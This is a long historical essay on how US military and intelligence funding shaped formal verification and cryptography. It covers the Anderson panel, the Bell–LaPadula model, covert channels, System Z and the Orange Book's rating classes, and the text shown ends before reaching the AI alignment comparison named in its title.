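# How military and intelligence sponsorship shaped research in formal methods and cryptography, and what that suggests for AI alignment

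## The sponsors, the two fields, and the ways money can steer research

Formal methods and cryptography are mathematical branches of computer science. Researchers in formal methods try to prove that a computer system does what its designers intended, and cryptographers try to protect messages and data from unauthorized access. Since the 1960s, military and intelligence agencies, above all in the United States, have funded work in both fields, bought the products, set rules for them and sometimes hidden what researchers found. Defense agencies now also take an interest in interpretability (explaining why an AI model does what it does) and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals they ought to pursue). The two older fields provide half a century of evidence on how such sponsors affect which problems researchers work on and how they define a solution.

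### Proving that a program works

A proof needs a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program should do. Take a three-line program that swaps two numbers, x and y:

```
x = x + y
y = x - y
x = x - y
```

Each line computes the right-hand side and stores the result under the name on the left. The specification is that x must end up with y's starting value, and y with x's starting value.

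A tester tries examples. If x starts as 3 and y as 5, then x becomes 8, y becomes 3 and x becomes 5, so the two values are swapped correctly. But if each number can be any whole number that fits in 32 binary digits, there are 2^64 possible starting pairs, or about 18 billion billion. A machine that tried a billion pairs every second would need nearly 600 years to try them all.

A proof that the program is correct uses letters instead, with a and b as the starting values. The first line makes x equal to a + b. The second makes y equal to (a + b) − b, which is a. The third makes x equal to (a + b) − a, which is b. This proves the program correct for every pair of starting values. Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969 published general rules for reasoning about programs this way, and formal verification, the main activity of formal methods, grew out of those rules.

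The argument that the swap works also assumes that x and y name two different places in the computer's memory. If another part of the system passes in the same place under both names, the first line doubles the number stored there, the second subtracts the result from itself, and the data the program was supposed to move is lost. The algebra is correct, but the model of memory behind it is wrong. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) lists as perhaps the most important limit of formal methods that a model may misdescribe the hardware or the other software around a program.

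Even so, proof finds errors that testing misses. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* describes a bug in the Java programming language's standard routine for sorting lists. Extensive testing had not exposed it, because the shortest list that triggers it has more than 67 million entries. The researchers found it in an afternoon by writing down precisely what the routine was meant to keep true as it ran.

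Engineers building a large system usually begin with a general requirement (for example, that no user may read files above that user's clearance), write a detailed specification to meet it, and then write code to meet the specification. A design proof shows that the specification meets the requirement, and a code proof shows that the program meets the specification. A system can have a flawless design proof even if its code doesn't follow the design, and this distinction is important to much of the later history.

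Formal methods take time and rare skills. According to the National Academies, industry began to use them only toward the end of the 1980s and used them little through the 1990s, because of added cost, difficult mathematics and poor tools. So for the field's first twenty years or so, a government agency with secrets to protect was among the few customers likely to pay for this work.

### Keeping a message secret

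A cipher is a rule for turning readable text into text that looks meaningless, and a key is the information that determines exactly how the rule works in a given use. The intended reader has the key, and cryptanalysis is the work of recovering the message without it.

In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of lectures for new staff of the US National Security Agency, David Boak (1973) described a cipher that replaces each letter with another, always in the same way. It might turn RECONNAISSANCE into SDEGBBXMLLXBED. The double N becomes a double B and the double S a double L, so the pattern of the word is still visible, and Boak called the cipher "duck soup", meaning easy to break.

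Good modern ciphers have no such pattern, and an attacker who finds no other weakness has to try keys one after another. Susan Landau (2014) explains in *Under the Radar*, her history of the NSA's part in protecting private communications, that each extra binary digit in the key doubles the work. Ten more digits multiply it by 1,024, which is why arguments about a few digits of key length could become so bitter.

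Keys also have to reach the people who need them. Boak described a code in which each entry is used only once, which defeats cryptanalysis but requires an impractical amount of paper. If 20 stations all need to send and receive, each needs one book for sending and 19 for receiving, for a total of 400 books. For 100 stations, the total is 10,000.

Public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed in print in 1976, removes much of that burden. Each person has two matched keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the private key unlocks it. The best-known version, RSA (named after Rivest, Shamir and Adleman), works even with small numbers. Suppose the receiver multiplies two primes, 3 and 11, to get 33, and publishes 33 together with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4 × 4 × 4 =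 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver, whose private exponent is 7, raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4.

The 7 comes from the primes, because 3 × 7 is 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. So anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key. Splitting 33 is easy, but RSA's security depends on how hard the splitting becomes when the primes have hundreds of digits.

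### Who paid, and what they wanted

The US government founded its defense research agency, ARPA, known as DARPA for most of the time since 1972, in 1958. Its managers funded ambitious computing research at universities and companies, including early work on time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once. In *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, a history of computer security in the US military, MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) found that many officers suspected ARPA cared too little about real defense needs. An Air Force panel complained in 1972 that ARPA's projects followed the lead researcher's interests. DARPA's later aims in formal methods were more specific. The subtitle of *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives that DARPA program's purpose as eliminating the bugs that an attacker can exploit.

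The Air Force's Electronic Systems Division, which had commissioned the 1972 panel, wanted to save money. No existing computer could safely hold files that some of its users had no clearance to see, and the panel estimated that working around this cost $100 million a year. It asked for $8 million of research. The division wanted multilevel security, meaning one machine that people with different clearances could share without information leaking to those with lower clearances.

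The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's communications. Boak told his trainees that both missions served a single purpose, a "net advantage" over the other side, and a later NSA director called them complementary. They are complementary as long as only the government's own people get the protection. Once the public has it, foreign governments and criminals can use it too, and each improvement makes some messages harder for the agency to read. Landau documents the NSA both helping and hindering private security. In the 1970s the agency warned IBM that Soviet agents were listening to IBM executives on the company's private microwave network. From the 1980s to the mid-1990s the agency worked against securing private communications, while still helping to secure some systems.

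Britain's counterpart is the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), which has the same two missions. The Ministry of Defence came to the subject mainly as a buyer of weapons and aircraft, worried about software whose failure could kill people. Outsiders know much less about what either sponsored than about American sponsorship. *Putting the spooks back in?*, a historical article, calls the post-war secret state a "lacuna" in the history of British computing, so the evidence here is mostly American.

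The remaining two American agencies are civilian. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives grants for basic science, mostly to universities, and relies on other scientists to judge the proposals. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, advised federal agencies on computers and, from 1972, issued guidance on protecting unclassified information. It had authority over standards but sometimes lacked the expertise. When it sought a cipher for federal use in 1973, a search that led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the NSA was the only government agency able to evaluate a candidate.

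### What the money is for

The US defense budget sorts research by how close it is to a product, and its category codes often come up in arguments about academic freedom. Sargent (2022), in *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)*, reproduces the official definitions. Category 6.1, basic research, is study "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", though in fields that bear on long-term national security. Category 6.2, applied research, starts from "a recognized and specific need". In category 6.3, advanced technology development, engineers build components into prototypes and test them in the field or in simulation. A new method of automated proof might count as 6.1, and a test aircraft running formally verified software as 6.3. Researchers can normally publish 6.1 work freely.

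These categories are a small part of defense spending, but some scientists depend on them heavily. Together they came to $18.9 billion in fiscal year 2025, or 13 percent of the research and development budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The largest share of that budget, 37 percent, went to upgrading equipment already in service or approved for full production. (The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, according to the same primer.) The previous edition, *Defense Primer* (2024), put the department's share of federal money for university research in computer and information sciences at 46 percent.

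### Two attitudes to secrecy

Inside the NSA, the people who protected communications and the people who protected computers disagreed about how research should be done. MacKenzie and Pottinger trace the difference to history as much as to mathematics. Communications security went back to the First World War. NSA experts decided what equipment the government needed, gave manufacturers detailed instructions and insisted on strict classification. They worked this way because even the general design of a cipher machine was useful to an enemy, and because a cipher can make a successful attack very unlikely but not impossible.

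Computer security grew up in the late 1960s and 1970s, largely among academics, who have to publish. Its early enthusiasts hoped to prove that no one could get into a system. George Jelen, an NSA officer, wrote in 1985 that if a system had been proved impenetrable, "there would appear to be nothing gained from secrecy". MacKenzie and Pottinger call the underlying question, why a provably secure design should be secret, heretical and naive, and both words seem fair. A proof covers only what is in the model, as the swap program shows, and designers of real systems found that they could not close every indirect channel through which data might leak. An attacker who can study the design can look for those omissions. Still, Jelen's remark explains why proof appealed to people who wanted an open field. Jelen also thought politics mattered, because the older specialty had matured when Americans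 generally trusted their government, and computer security after Watergate had weakened that trust.

Secrecy was slow to ease. Computer security specialists with NSA grants could not openly say who was paying them, and NSA staff at technical meetings normally could not say where they worked. Stephen Walker, who had worked at the NSA and ARPA before joining the Office of the Secretary of Defense, wanted a center that would evaluate commercial computers openly and persuade companies instead of commanding them. In 1980 he proposed putting it in the National Bureau of Standards. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, pounded his desk and told him, "I will never let that happen." Inman then offered to house the center at the NSA, on terms he had already worked out privately with Walker's boss, and agreed that it should not run the way communications security did. The center became the government's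 main evaluator of computer security, and it was more open than the secretive agency that housed it.

### Five ways to steer, and one recurring difficulty

A sponsor can influence a field by at least five routes, and they often operate together.

- It can define the problem. The Air Force paid for a mathematical account of military secrecy, the Bell–LaPadula model, and researchers who adopted the model adopted its meaning of "secure" as well.
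- It can buy to a standard. The Defense Department's Orange Book set out what a computer system needed for each security rating. A company that wanted the top rating had every reason to produce the kind of proof the book required, and not much reason to produce any other.
- It can influence public standards, as the NSA did with DES. A federal standard affects what vendors can sell to the government, other buyers often follow, and so the choice reaches people who never had any dealings with the sponsor.
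- It can keep results secret, by classifying its own work, by obtaining an order that forbids an inventor to disclose a patent application, or by asking academics to submit papers for review before they publish.
- It can give grants. Officials choose among proposals, and researchers notice which ones succeed.

Grants also steer research outside defense. *How funding structures for HIV/AIDS research shape outputs and utilization*, a Swiss case study, starts from Dietmar Braun's point that funding agencies partly determine what scientists investigate and which scientists do it. Many of the scientists quoted in *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* complained about this influence, though some thought it proper for society to direct research toward its pressing problems. Their complaints are decent evidence that scientists feel steered, but weaker evidence that a field went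 somewhere it otherwise would not have.

Nearly every claim about a sponsor's influence is hard to test because nobody can observe what researchers would have studied without the sponsor. Oceanography is an example from outside computing. The philosophical paper *Looking beyond values* recounts that after the Second World War, oceanographers studied currents rather than fish, and that the US Navy, which was paying, cared about the sea as something that sound and submarines travel through. The topic clearly suited the sponsor. But to say how much the Navy changed the research, one would need to know who else would have paid for research, on what topics, and whether the scientists who took Navy money were already interested in currents.

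The same doubt applies to formal methods. By 1972 proving programs correct was already a busy academic subject, partly because of a general alarm about unreliable software that had nothing to do with espionage. Military sponsors may have created some of the work, or only paid for work that would have happened anyway. In cryptography, by contrast, Landau notes that for decades after the war research was largely limited to the NSA, and that private industry began its own work by the 1970s because computers were about to enter everyday consumer business. The question there is what outsiders would have discovered earlier if the field had been open. The NSA's own files might help answer it, but they are the records least likely to be available.

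In 1976 the Air Force's computer security funding suddenly stopped, which allows a partial comparison of research with and without a sponsor's money. Superiors had lost interest in paying for what they may have regarded as the whole Defense Department's problem. Work in the area continued, but according to one account that MacKenzie and Pottinger quote, the department had trouble recovering from the gap.

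## How military secrecy rules became the mathematical definition of a secure computer

Before it stopped funding the work in 1976, the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division paid for an exact definition of a secure computer, which dominated military computer security research for about a decade. The definition is nearly a mathematical translation of the rules for handling secret papers. Governments had followed such rules for generations and needed a mathematical version only when people began to share computers.

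### Hostile users on a shared machine

Early computers ran one person's job at a time, and users came back later for the results. On a time-sharing system, many people type at terminals at once, and their programs and data share the machine's memory. By 1963 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a system that could serve 24 users. Universities had to stop one program from overwriting another, but they worried much less about who could read what. MacKenzie and Pottinger mention that in the late 1980s the shared system MacKenzie used at Edinburgh still accepted a four-letter password.

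Intelligence agencies had to be stricter. Bernard Peters of the NSA explained why at a computing conference in 1967, arguing that a shared system must treat its users' programs as hostile. Some commercial machines already stopped a program from writing to another program's memory but still let it read that memory, which is just as serious if the data is secret. Peters wanted to confine the critical code to a few small units that some authority could certify. He guessed that doing this properly would add at most about 10 percent to the cost of the operating system, the software that controls the machine.

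The same year, a defense contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on a computer that it also used for a classified aircraft project, and the Defense Department realized it had no policy on this. The department set up a task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a defense research institute, and the task force reported in February 1970.

The task force proposed copying the paper system. Every user, terminal, file and job would carry a flag marking it as top secret, secret, confidential or unclassified, along with any special compartment, such as the clearance for nuclear weapons data. Users could read files at or below their own level, a rule people later called "no read up". The task force recognized that computers would complicate this. For example, a program might calculate a weapon's range from several files, and the answer might be more sensitive than anything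 in them. The report remained classified until 1975.

### The Anderson panel and the security kernel

Major Roger Schell of the Electronic Systems Division thought the Ware task force had listed the problems but offered almost no solutions. In 1972 he commissioned a second panel, which included two NSA employees. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented the panel's findings. The government had been sending "tiger teams" to try to break into its own computers, and every known attempt had succeeded. The panel estimated that a person familiar with a typical system could find and exploit a flaw for less than $3,000. After one break-in, programmers spent 10 to 15 person-years making more than 250 changes to a large operating system. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of effort.

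The panel concluded that patching was futile, because a failed attack would show only that the attackers had not been good enough, and fixing one flaw did not reveal how many were left. It also roughly estimated that insecure computers cost the Air Force $100 million a year. The service spent about $347 million a year on the relevant staff and equipment, and the panel thought that separate machines, night shifts for classified work and extra clearances had pushed this 40 percent above what secure sharing would cost. By that reckoning, secure sharing would cost about $248 million, or $99 million less. The 40 percent was a guess, but the estimate gave Schell an economic argument as well as a military one.

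Schell's own contribution was the security kernel, a small core that would contain all the security functions. Designers would build the system around it instead of adding protections to a finished operating system, and every attempt by a program to reach data would have to go through it. The panel required that nobody be able to tamper with the kernel, that no program be able to bypass it, and that it be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Honeywell's commercial operating system, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too large to meet the last requirement. A demonstration kernel that the Air Force later commissioned had about 1,000.

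The $8 million the panel requested would have paid for a mathematical model, a kernel design and one working prototype. Anderson listed three companion programs separately, at $5.7 million, $4.9 million and $10.95 million. The model came first because without it nobody could say what the kernel should enforce or tell when it was finished.

Schell later promoted the idea to Air Force readers in *Computer Security* (Schell, 2013), an article first published in 1979. It opens with an imaginary KGB officer telling colleagues that penetrating American computers is the greatest intelligence breakthrough since the codebreaking of the Second World War. Schell argued that a model would lift the evaluation of a system above a "game of wits with an attacker", because an evaluator could check that the kernel followed the model instead of trying to imagine every attack.

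### The Bell–LaPadula model

Schell's office paid two teams to work on models, one at Case Western Reserve University and one at the Mitre Corporation, a nonprofit engineering company that worked for the Air Force. Mitre's version became the standard. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula 1973) used concepts from general systems theory, an abstract mathematics of systems of all kinds, to define "security" and "compromise" precisely. By 1976, Bell and LaPadula had refined the model into roughly the following form.

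The model contains subjects, which are users and the programs running on their behalf, and objects, such as files. Each has a level, made up of a rank (from unclassified to top secret) and a set of compartments. One level dominates another if its rank is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments. "Secret, nuclear" therefore dominates "confidential, nuclear" but does not dominate "confidential, cryptography". Write L(x) for the level of x, and ≥ for "dominates". The system is in a secure state if it has three properties:

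- The simple security property, or "no read up": if a subject s can read an object o, then L(s) ≥ L(o).
- The *-property (pronounced "star property"), or "no write down": if a subject can read an object p and at the same time write to an object q, then L(q) ≥ L(p).
- Discretionary security: a table of individual permissions must also allow the access. Users can grant each other permissions, but only within the limits of the other two rules.

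The Ware proposals already included the "no read up" rule. The *-property deals with a danger that paper documents do not pose. A person with a secret clearance could always copy a secret into an unclassified memo, but the government trusts the people it has cleared. It cannot trust every program they run. Daniel Edwards, one of the NSA members of the Anderson panel, introduced the term "Trojan horse" for a program that does its visible job while secretly breaking the rules.

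Suppose an analyst with a secret clearance opens a secret file using a text editor that an enemy agent wrote. The editor runs with the analyst's clearance, so it may read the file. It then tries to copy the text into an unclassified file, where the agent, who has no clearance, could read it. The *-property blocks the copy because the editor is reading a secret object and "unclassified" does not dominate "secret". This works even if nobody has inspected the editor or suspects it.

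Bell and LaPadula also proved what they called the Basic Security Theorem. Describe a system by its starting state and by W, the set of changes that it can make from one state to the next. A secure system is one that can never reach an insecure state. The theorem is that a system is secure if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The starting state is secure.
2. No change in W creates an access that violates a property, or leaves in place an old access that has come to violate one (because a level has changed, for instance).

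The proof is by induction. The system starts in a secure state, and every permitted change from a secure state leads to another secure state, so the system stays secure after any number of changes.

Bell and LaPadula stressed the practical benefit of having to check only one change at a time when designing a system, though they noted exceptions. By 1979 Schell was telling Air Force readers that any kernel design precisely following the model was "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never thought of.

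### A ruined account in a secure system

All three properties govern who may access what, and the two based on military classification levels serve only to stop information from moving to a lower level. A system can satisfy all three even if its data becomes worthless.

Suppose a bank labels its account file confidential and employs a clerk with no clearance. The clerk's program, which has read only unclassified files, tries to replace a customer's $500 balance with $0 without reading the old balance. The simple security property allows this because it restricts only reading, and the program reads nothing above its level. The *-property allows it because the account file is classified at least as high as the files the program has read. The table of permissions might stop the clerk, but the rules based on military levels, which no user can relax, would not, because they only prevent secrets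 from leaking.

Banks care more about preventing unauthorized changes to data, a goal they call integrity, than about preventing leaks. They have no elaborate system of clearances for a multilevel computer to enforce. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney gave the commercial reply in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Their model rests on two old ideas from accounting practice.

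One is the well-formed transaction. Staff can change important data only by running a certified program that keeps the books consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does by recording every payment in two places. A separate check then confirms, for instance, that yesterday's balance plus deposits minus withdrawals equals today's balance. The other is separation of duty. The employee who orders goods should not also confirm their arrival and approve the payment, so that fraud takes at least two people.

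The system replaces levels with a list of which user may run which program on which data. The clerk from the example could run a program that records a deposit but could not overwrite the balance directly.

The armed forces need integrity too, since an enemy who altered a missile's target coordinates could do as much harm as one who read them. Mitre researchers modeled integrity in Air Force-sponsored work in the 1970s. In one version, Kenneth Biba reversed the Bell–LaPadula rules so that untrustworthy subjects could not write to trustworthy data. But MacKenzie and Pottinger judge that integrity was never as prominent a concern in military security as confidentiality. The National Academies point out that a formal model is useful only if it captures relevant properties, and which properties are relevant depends on the user.

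### Exceptions and leaks become research topics

Even people who wanted exactly what the Air Force wanted found the definition awkward to apply. A print spooler, for example, the program that collects documents and sends them to the printers, has to read top-secret documents and queue them for a top-secret printer. It also has to queue unclassified documents for an unclassified printer, but the *-property forbids a program with access to top-secret data from writing there. The designers could provide separate printing paths for every level or exempt the spooler from the rule.

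Designers mostly made exemptions, and called the exempt programs trusted subjects. Backup programs and network connections also needed exemptions. Each one added work for the verifiers, who had to prove that the kernel enforced the rules and also that every trusted subject would behave properly under attack.

Leaks through parts of the machine that the model did not cover were harder to deal with. They are called covert channels, a name Butler Lampson of Xerox introduced into the open literature in 1973. Suppose a Trojan horse with top-secret access may read an unclassified file that an uncleared program may both read and write. Like any practical shared system, this one locks a file while a program is reading it, to prevent changes. Once a second, the uncleared program tries to write to the file. To send a 1, the Trojan horse reads the file at that moment, so the attempt fails. To send a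 0, it leaves the file alone, and the attempt succeeds.

Every access in this exchange obeys the *-property, because the lock is not an object in the model. At one digit a second, the Trojan horse could send a 56-digit encryption key in less than a minute. In a variant that uses the clock, one program keeps the processor busy until an agreed moment, and the other decodes the message from how long it had to wait.

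If designers treated the lock as an object, setting it would count as writing down, so a highly cleared program could no longer safely read a low-level file that somebody might be changing. David Reed and Rajendra Kanodia at MIT got around this problem with event counts, which let a reader detect that a file has changed without leaving any trace of having read it. Closing all such channels proved impractical because programs on a shared machine always share something, and removing the sharing often slowed the machine badly. The designers of a kernel for IBM's System/370 computers settled for reducing covert channels to "acceptable bandwidths".

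A theoretical result in 1976 made complete certainty look even more remote. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no general method can decide, for every protection system, whether a subject might someday acquire a right it should not have. They showed that a table of permissions can imitate any computer program, leaking the forbidden right exactly when the program stops. A general method for detecting leaks would therefore also determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in the 1930s.

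Strictly, this result concerns permissions, though MacKenzie and Pottinger treat it as a result about covert channels, or hidden signals. It was discouraging for anyone who hoped for an automatic test of security, but it does not rule out proofs about particular, simpler systems.

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI International, a research institute in California, proposed a definition of security they called noninterference, which covers both permissions and hidden signals. Under this definition, a system is secure if deleting every command given by highly cleared users would not change any of the results that uncleared users see.

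The file lock fails this test. Some of the uncleared program's attempts to write fail when the Trojan horse's commands are in the list, but all of them succeed when those commands are removed. The uncleared program's results therefore differ, so the definition classes the system as insecure even if nobody thought of locks beforehand. But the definition is very strict. Real machines have to share printers and release summaries, and critics complained that noninterference made the conflict between security and usefulness worse.

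### System Z

In the mid-1980s John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory criticized the Basic Security Theorem using an imaginary computer called System Z. It begins in a secure state and responds to any request by lowering every subject and every object to the lowest security level. Because everything is then at the same level, every read and every write satisfies both the simple security property and the *-property. Each state that System Z reaches is secure by the definition, and the theorem's conditions hold, even though an uncleared user can now open files that were top secret before the request.

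The model's defenders replied that it was a tool for describing systems and had to fit its use. Newton's physics leaves out nuclear forces, but it is not considered refuted for that reason. They could also point to tranquility, the assumption that levels do not change while subjects and objects are in use, which makes System Z impossible. And if an organization had decided to declassify everything it owned, System Z would be doing what the organization wanted, and no general definition of security could distinguish that case from a breach. MacKenzie and Pottinger leave open whether System Z refutes the model. Part of the trouble was that people were not always arguing about the same mathematics. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restated the whole model in modern notation to make the discussion more exact.

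The defense works for any computer whose designers have fixed the labels or strictly limited who can change them. But then much of the security comes from that restriction, which isn't one of the three properties. McLean's criticism of the theorem also still holds, because the induction works for any condition that can be checked one state at a time. If we replace the *-property with its opposite, so that programs may write secrets only downward, the same argument proves that the system will always remain "secure". So the theorem is useful to a designer who already has the right definition, but it gives no evidence that the definition is right. Schell claimed more than the mathematics supported when he told Air Force readers that security theorems made a kernel design penetration-proof.

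System Z violates noninterference, at least if a cleared user has written anything in the files, because what the uncleared user reads after the downgrade depends on what the cleared user did earlier.

### What the Air Force's definition favored

The Anderson panel took its table of subjects, objects and permissions from academic work by Scott Graham and Peter Denning, which did not depend on military ranks. Lampson's work on covert channels also began with a civilian question, how to keep a computer service from leaking its customers' data, although defense specialists already knew of the problem. Academic researchers would very probably have studied access control and leaks without military sponsorship. The military contributed the hierarchy of clearances and the decision to define "secure" as preventing information from moving down it.

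The Case Western team arrived at a similar model, which suggests that the model came more from the secrecy rules than from the preferences of two mathematicians at Mitre. But both teams worked for the same Air Force office, so we can't tell from the similarity what researchers with a different sponsor would have produced.

Besides integrity, the definition left out availability, meaning that the system works when people need it. A computer that refuses every request satisfies all three properties because it allows no forbidden access. Some omissions were deliberate. The Anderson panel assumed that other measures would identify users reliably, guard the buildings and protect the communication lines, and it left networks for exploratory research. Those choices were reasonable for a guarded military computer center in 1972 but suited the later networks of small machines much less well.

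The Air Force never finished the system it had set out to build. Its main candidate was Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT had helped to create with security in mind. *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (Schroeder, Clark et al., 1977) describes three years of work, sponsored by Honeywell, the Air Force and ARPA, to simplify the core of Multics so that a security audit might be feasible. David Clark later wrote the commercial reply with Wilson. Once Schell's superiors lost interest, support in Congress weakened as well. After the sudden cutoff in 1976, the Air Force published an incomplete specification for a secure Multics, without formal approval, so that others could use the ideas.

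The cutoff did much less damage to the definition. Bell and LaPadula had published their fullest account of it in March 1976. SRI researchers, with grants from other government agencies, continued designing an entire operating system around what was basically the Bell–LaPadula model. Stephen Walker started a new program for the whole Defense Department in 1978. When officials then began writing criteria for rating commercial computers, the Bell–LaPadula model was the only widely accepted definition of "secure."

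## How a purchasing standard set the work of program verifiers

The Bell–LaPadula model gave designers a definition of a secure computer. Buyers also needed evidence that a particular machine met it, and the break-ins of the early 1970s had shown that passing a test was weak evidence. So government agencies paid researchers to try to prove that machines met the definition. The largest attempts of the 1970s fell short, and by the mid-1980s the government influenced the same researchers mainly as a customer, through a rating system that specified how much proof each grade of computer needed.

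### Three projects that fell short

SRI began designing its Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1973. The NSA was paying for it, according to Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Lipner had worked on the Air Force projects at Mitre and later managed secure products at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The SRI researchers wanted to verify a whole operating system rather than just a kernel, partly because a kernel would have tied them to one security model. They arranged the system in layers of modules and wrote a 400-page formal specification. Most of the proof work went into showing that the specification fitted the security model, and little of it dealt with the code. In their 1980 report, the researchers suggested that PSOS might stand for "potentially secure operating system", because they had designed it so that somebody might one day prove both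 the design and the program.

A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which wanted to run the Unix operating system securely on a small DEC computer, instead concentrated on the kernel's lowest-level code and gave less attention to specifications. The team verified 35 to 40 percent of the kernel and never finished. Its members said they could have verified the rest with enough resources, but nobody tested that claim.

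The third project was the Defense Department's purchase of Autodin II, a network meant to carry data at several levels of classification. One group of bidders, which included the main contractor for ARPA's network, proposed adding encryption to a network like ARPA's. A rival group led by Western Union offered a security kernel and formal verification, and won the contract in late 1976. But the department's request for proposals had not adequately defined "kernel" or the verification it wanted, and the project ended up in court over the meaning of "formal specification". The system won security certification two and a half years late, but in 1982 the department canceled it and revived the encryption proposal.

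### The government as customer and judge

Autodin II showed that a customer who wants to buy proof first has to define what counts as proof. Contractors had been building secure systems to government order, but Stephen Walker, by then in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, was already working on a different approach. Under the Computer Security Initiative, which he launched in 1978, ordinary computer companies would build security into the products they sold to everyone, and the government would grade the results.

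Lipner could not establish exactly what prompted the change, but vendors objected to it less than to building a kernel to the government's specifications. Marvin Schaefer, who became chief scientist of the NSA's evaluation center in 1982, gives a practical reason in his memoir, *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* The department's one-off systems were becoming expensive to maintain because manufacturers discontinued the hardware and developers moved on to other projects.

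Walker kept funding research. In 1980 he wrote that the spread of trusted systems depended more on progress in verification than on any other activity, and he made verification the initiative's main technical program.

The evaluation center opened inside the NSA in 1981, as Admiral Inman had insisted at his meeting with Walker in August 1980. Roger Schell, who had promoted the kernel at the Air Force, became its deputy director. A 1982 directive told the center to write criteria, evaluate systems against them, and conduct and sponsor research. The same organization could therefore decide what kind of proof earned a rating, judge the proofs, and fund work on better methods. It evaluated products free of charge and published a list of them, which vendors could use in advertising and procurement officers could use in purchase specifications. In 1985 it became the National Computer Security Center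 (NCSC).

The center's criteria, officially titled *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, became known as the Orange Book after the cover of the 1983 edition. According to Schaefer, specialists had replaced the word "secure" with "trusted" once they accepted that they could not close every leak. In December 1985 the Department of Defense (1985) made the book mandatory for its own technical evaluations. According to the preface, the book was meant to provide a yardstick for users, guidance for manufacturers, and a basis for writing security requirements into purchases. In a guide for federal buyers, the NCSC also treated the book as the source of requirements for trusted systems.

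### From D to A1

The first plan required more proof than the final book. In 1979 Grace Nibaldi of Mitre outlined levels numbered 0 to 6. Level 4 required proof that a detailed specification fitted the security model. Level 5 also required proof that the source code fitted the specification, and level 6 called for analysis of the machine instructions compiled from that code. Nibaldi added that verified hardware was needed too, but did not expect anyone to achieve it in the 1980s.

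The authors at the center first had to decide whether the standard should have ranked levels at all. A Mitre report by Anne-Marie Claybrook proposed letting developers choose the features and kinds of evidence that suited an application. A machine that only processed fixed transactions, for example, would not need every protection that a machine open to programmers needed. Schell argued from his years in military procurement that purchasing officers knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare technical ideas, so they needed a simple ranking. He won the argument, and Dan Edwards of the NSA devised labels modeled on bond ratings.

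Schaefer reproduces the classes from the May 1982 draft, along with the systems that the authors thought might fit them:

| Class | What it added | Candidate in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for systems that fail the other classes | None needed |
| C1 | Users identify themselves and control access to their files | Unix |
| C2 | A log that ties actions to individual users | Security add-ons for IBM's large computers |
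| B1 | Classification labels, with rules that users cannot relax | An older Honeywell system with labels added |
| B2 | A model of the security policy, labels on everything users can reach, attention to covert channels | The commercial version of Multics |
| B3 | A design that separates security code from everything else | The redesigned Multics that the Air Force never finished |
| A1 | A formal specification and proof that it fits the model | SCOMP, a Honeywell communications computer, and three others |
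| A2 | Proof that the program fits the specification | None |

An A1 machine had the same functions as a B3 machine but came with stronger evidence that it was secure. Insiders called B1 "training wheels" because they expected vendors to start there and move to the higher classes as demand grew.

The drafts kept A2, but the book published in August 1983 omitted it and has only a short section on what might lie "beyond" A1. So even at the top of the scale, a developer had to prove the design but not the code, though the book did require an informal argument that the code matched the specification.

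### What code proof would have cost

Schaefer's explanation is that it made no sense to define a class that nobody could reach and that the center would have to redefine if the technology ever caught up. The productivity and number of verifiers at the time support this. The best benchmark was the Encrypted Packet Interface, a security program of over 4,000 lines and one of the few early verification projects that anyone finished. Researchers verified it with Gypsy, a system Donald Good had developed at the University of Texas. Trained specialists had managed perhaps two to six lines of verified code per working day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

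At that speed, one specialist would need between 4,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 670 and 4,000 ÷ 2 = 2,000 working days for a program of 4,000 lines. The same division for two kernels whose developers were aiming at A1 gives the following, counting 250 working days to the year:

| Program | Size | Working days | Years for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000-line program | 4,000 lines | 670 to 2,000 | 3 to 8 |
| SCOMP kernel | About 10,000 lines | 1,700 to 5,000 | 7 to 20 |
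| DEC's VAX kernel | Almost 50,000 statements | 8,300 to 25,000 | 33 to 100 |

SCOMP also had about 10,000 lines of trusted software outside the kernel, which would double its figure. These are rough estimates because the rate comes from one project, a statement isn't exactly a line, and a large program may well be harder to verify per line than a small one. Still, ten specialists might have spent three to ten years on the VAX kernel, and its programmers would have had to stop changing the code. Boyer and Moore (1983), in *Proof-Checking, Theorem-Proving, and Program Verification*, estimated that checking a program's proofs by machine cost between 2 and 30 times as much as developing the program normally. The largest program they knew to have been verified this way had 4,211 lines.

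The kernels had also grown much larger than the Air Force's demonstration version. Schaefer recalls that the center's drafters decided the Anderson panel had been mistaken to demand a small kernel and asked for a "sufficiently simple" one instead.

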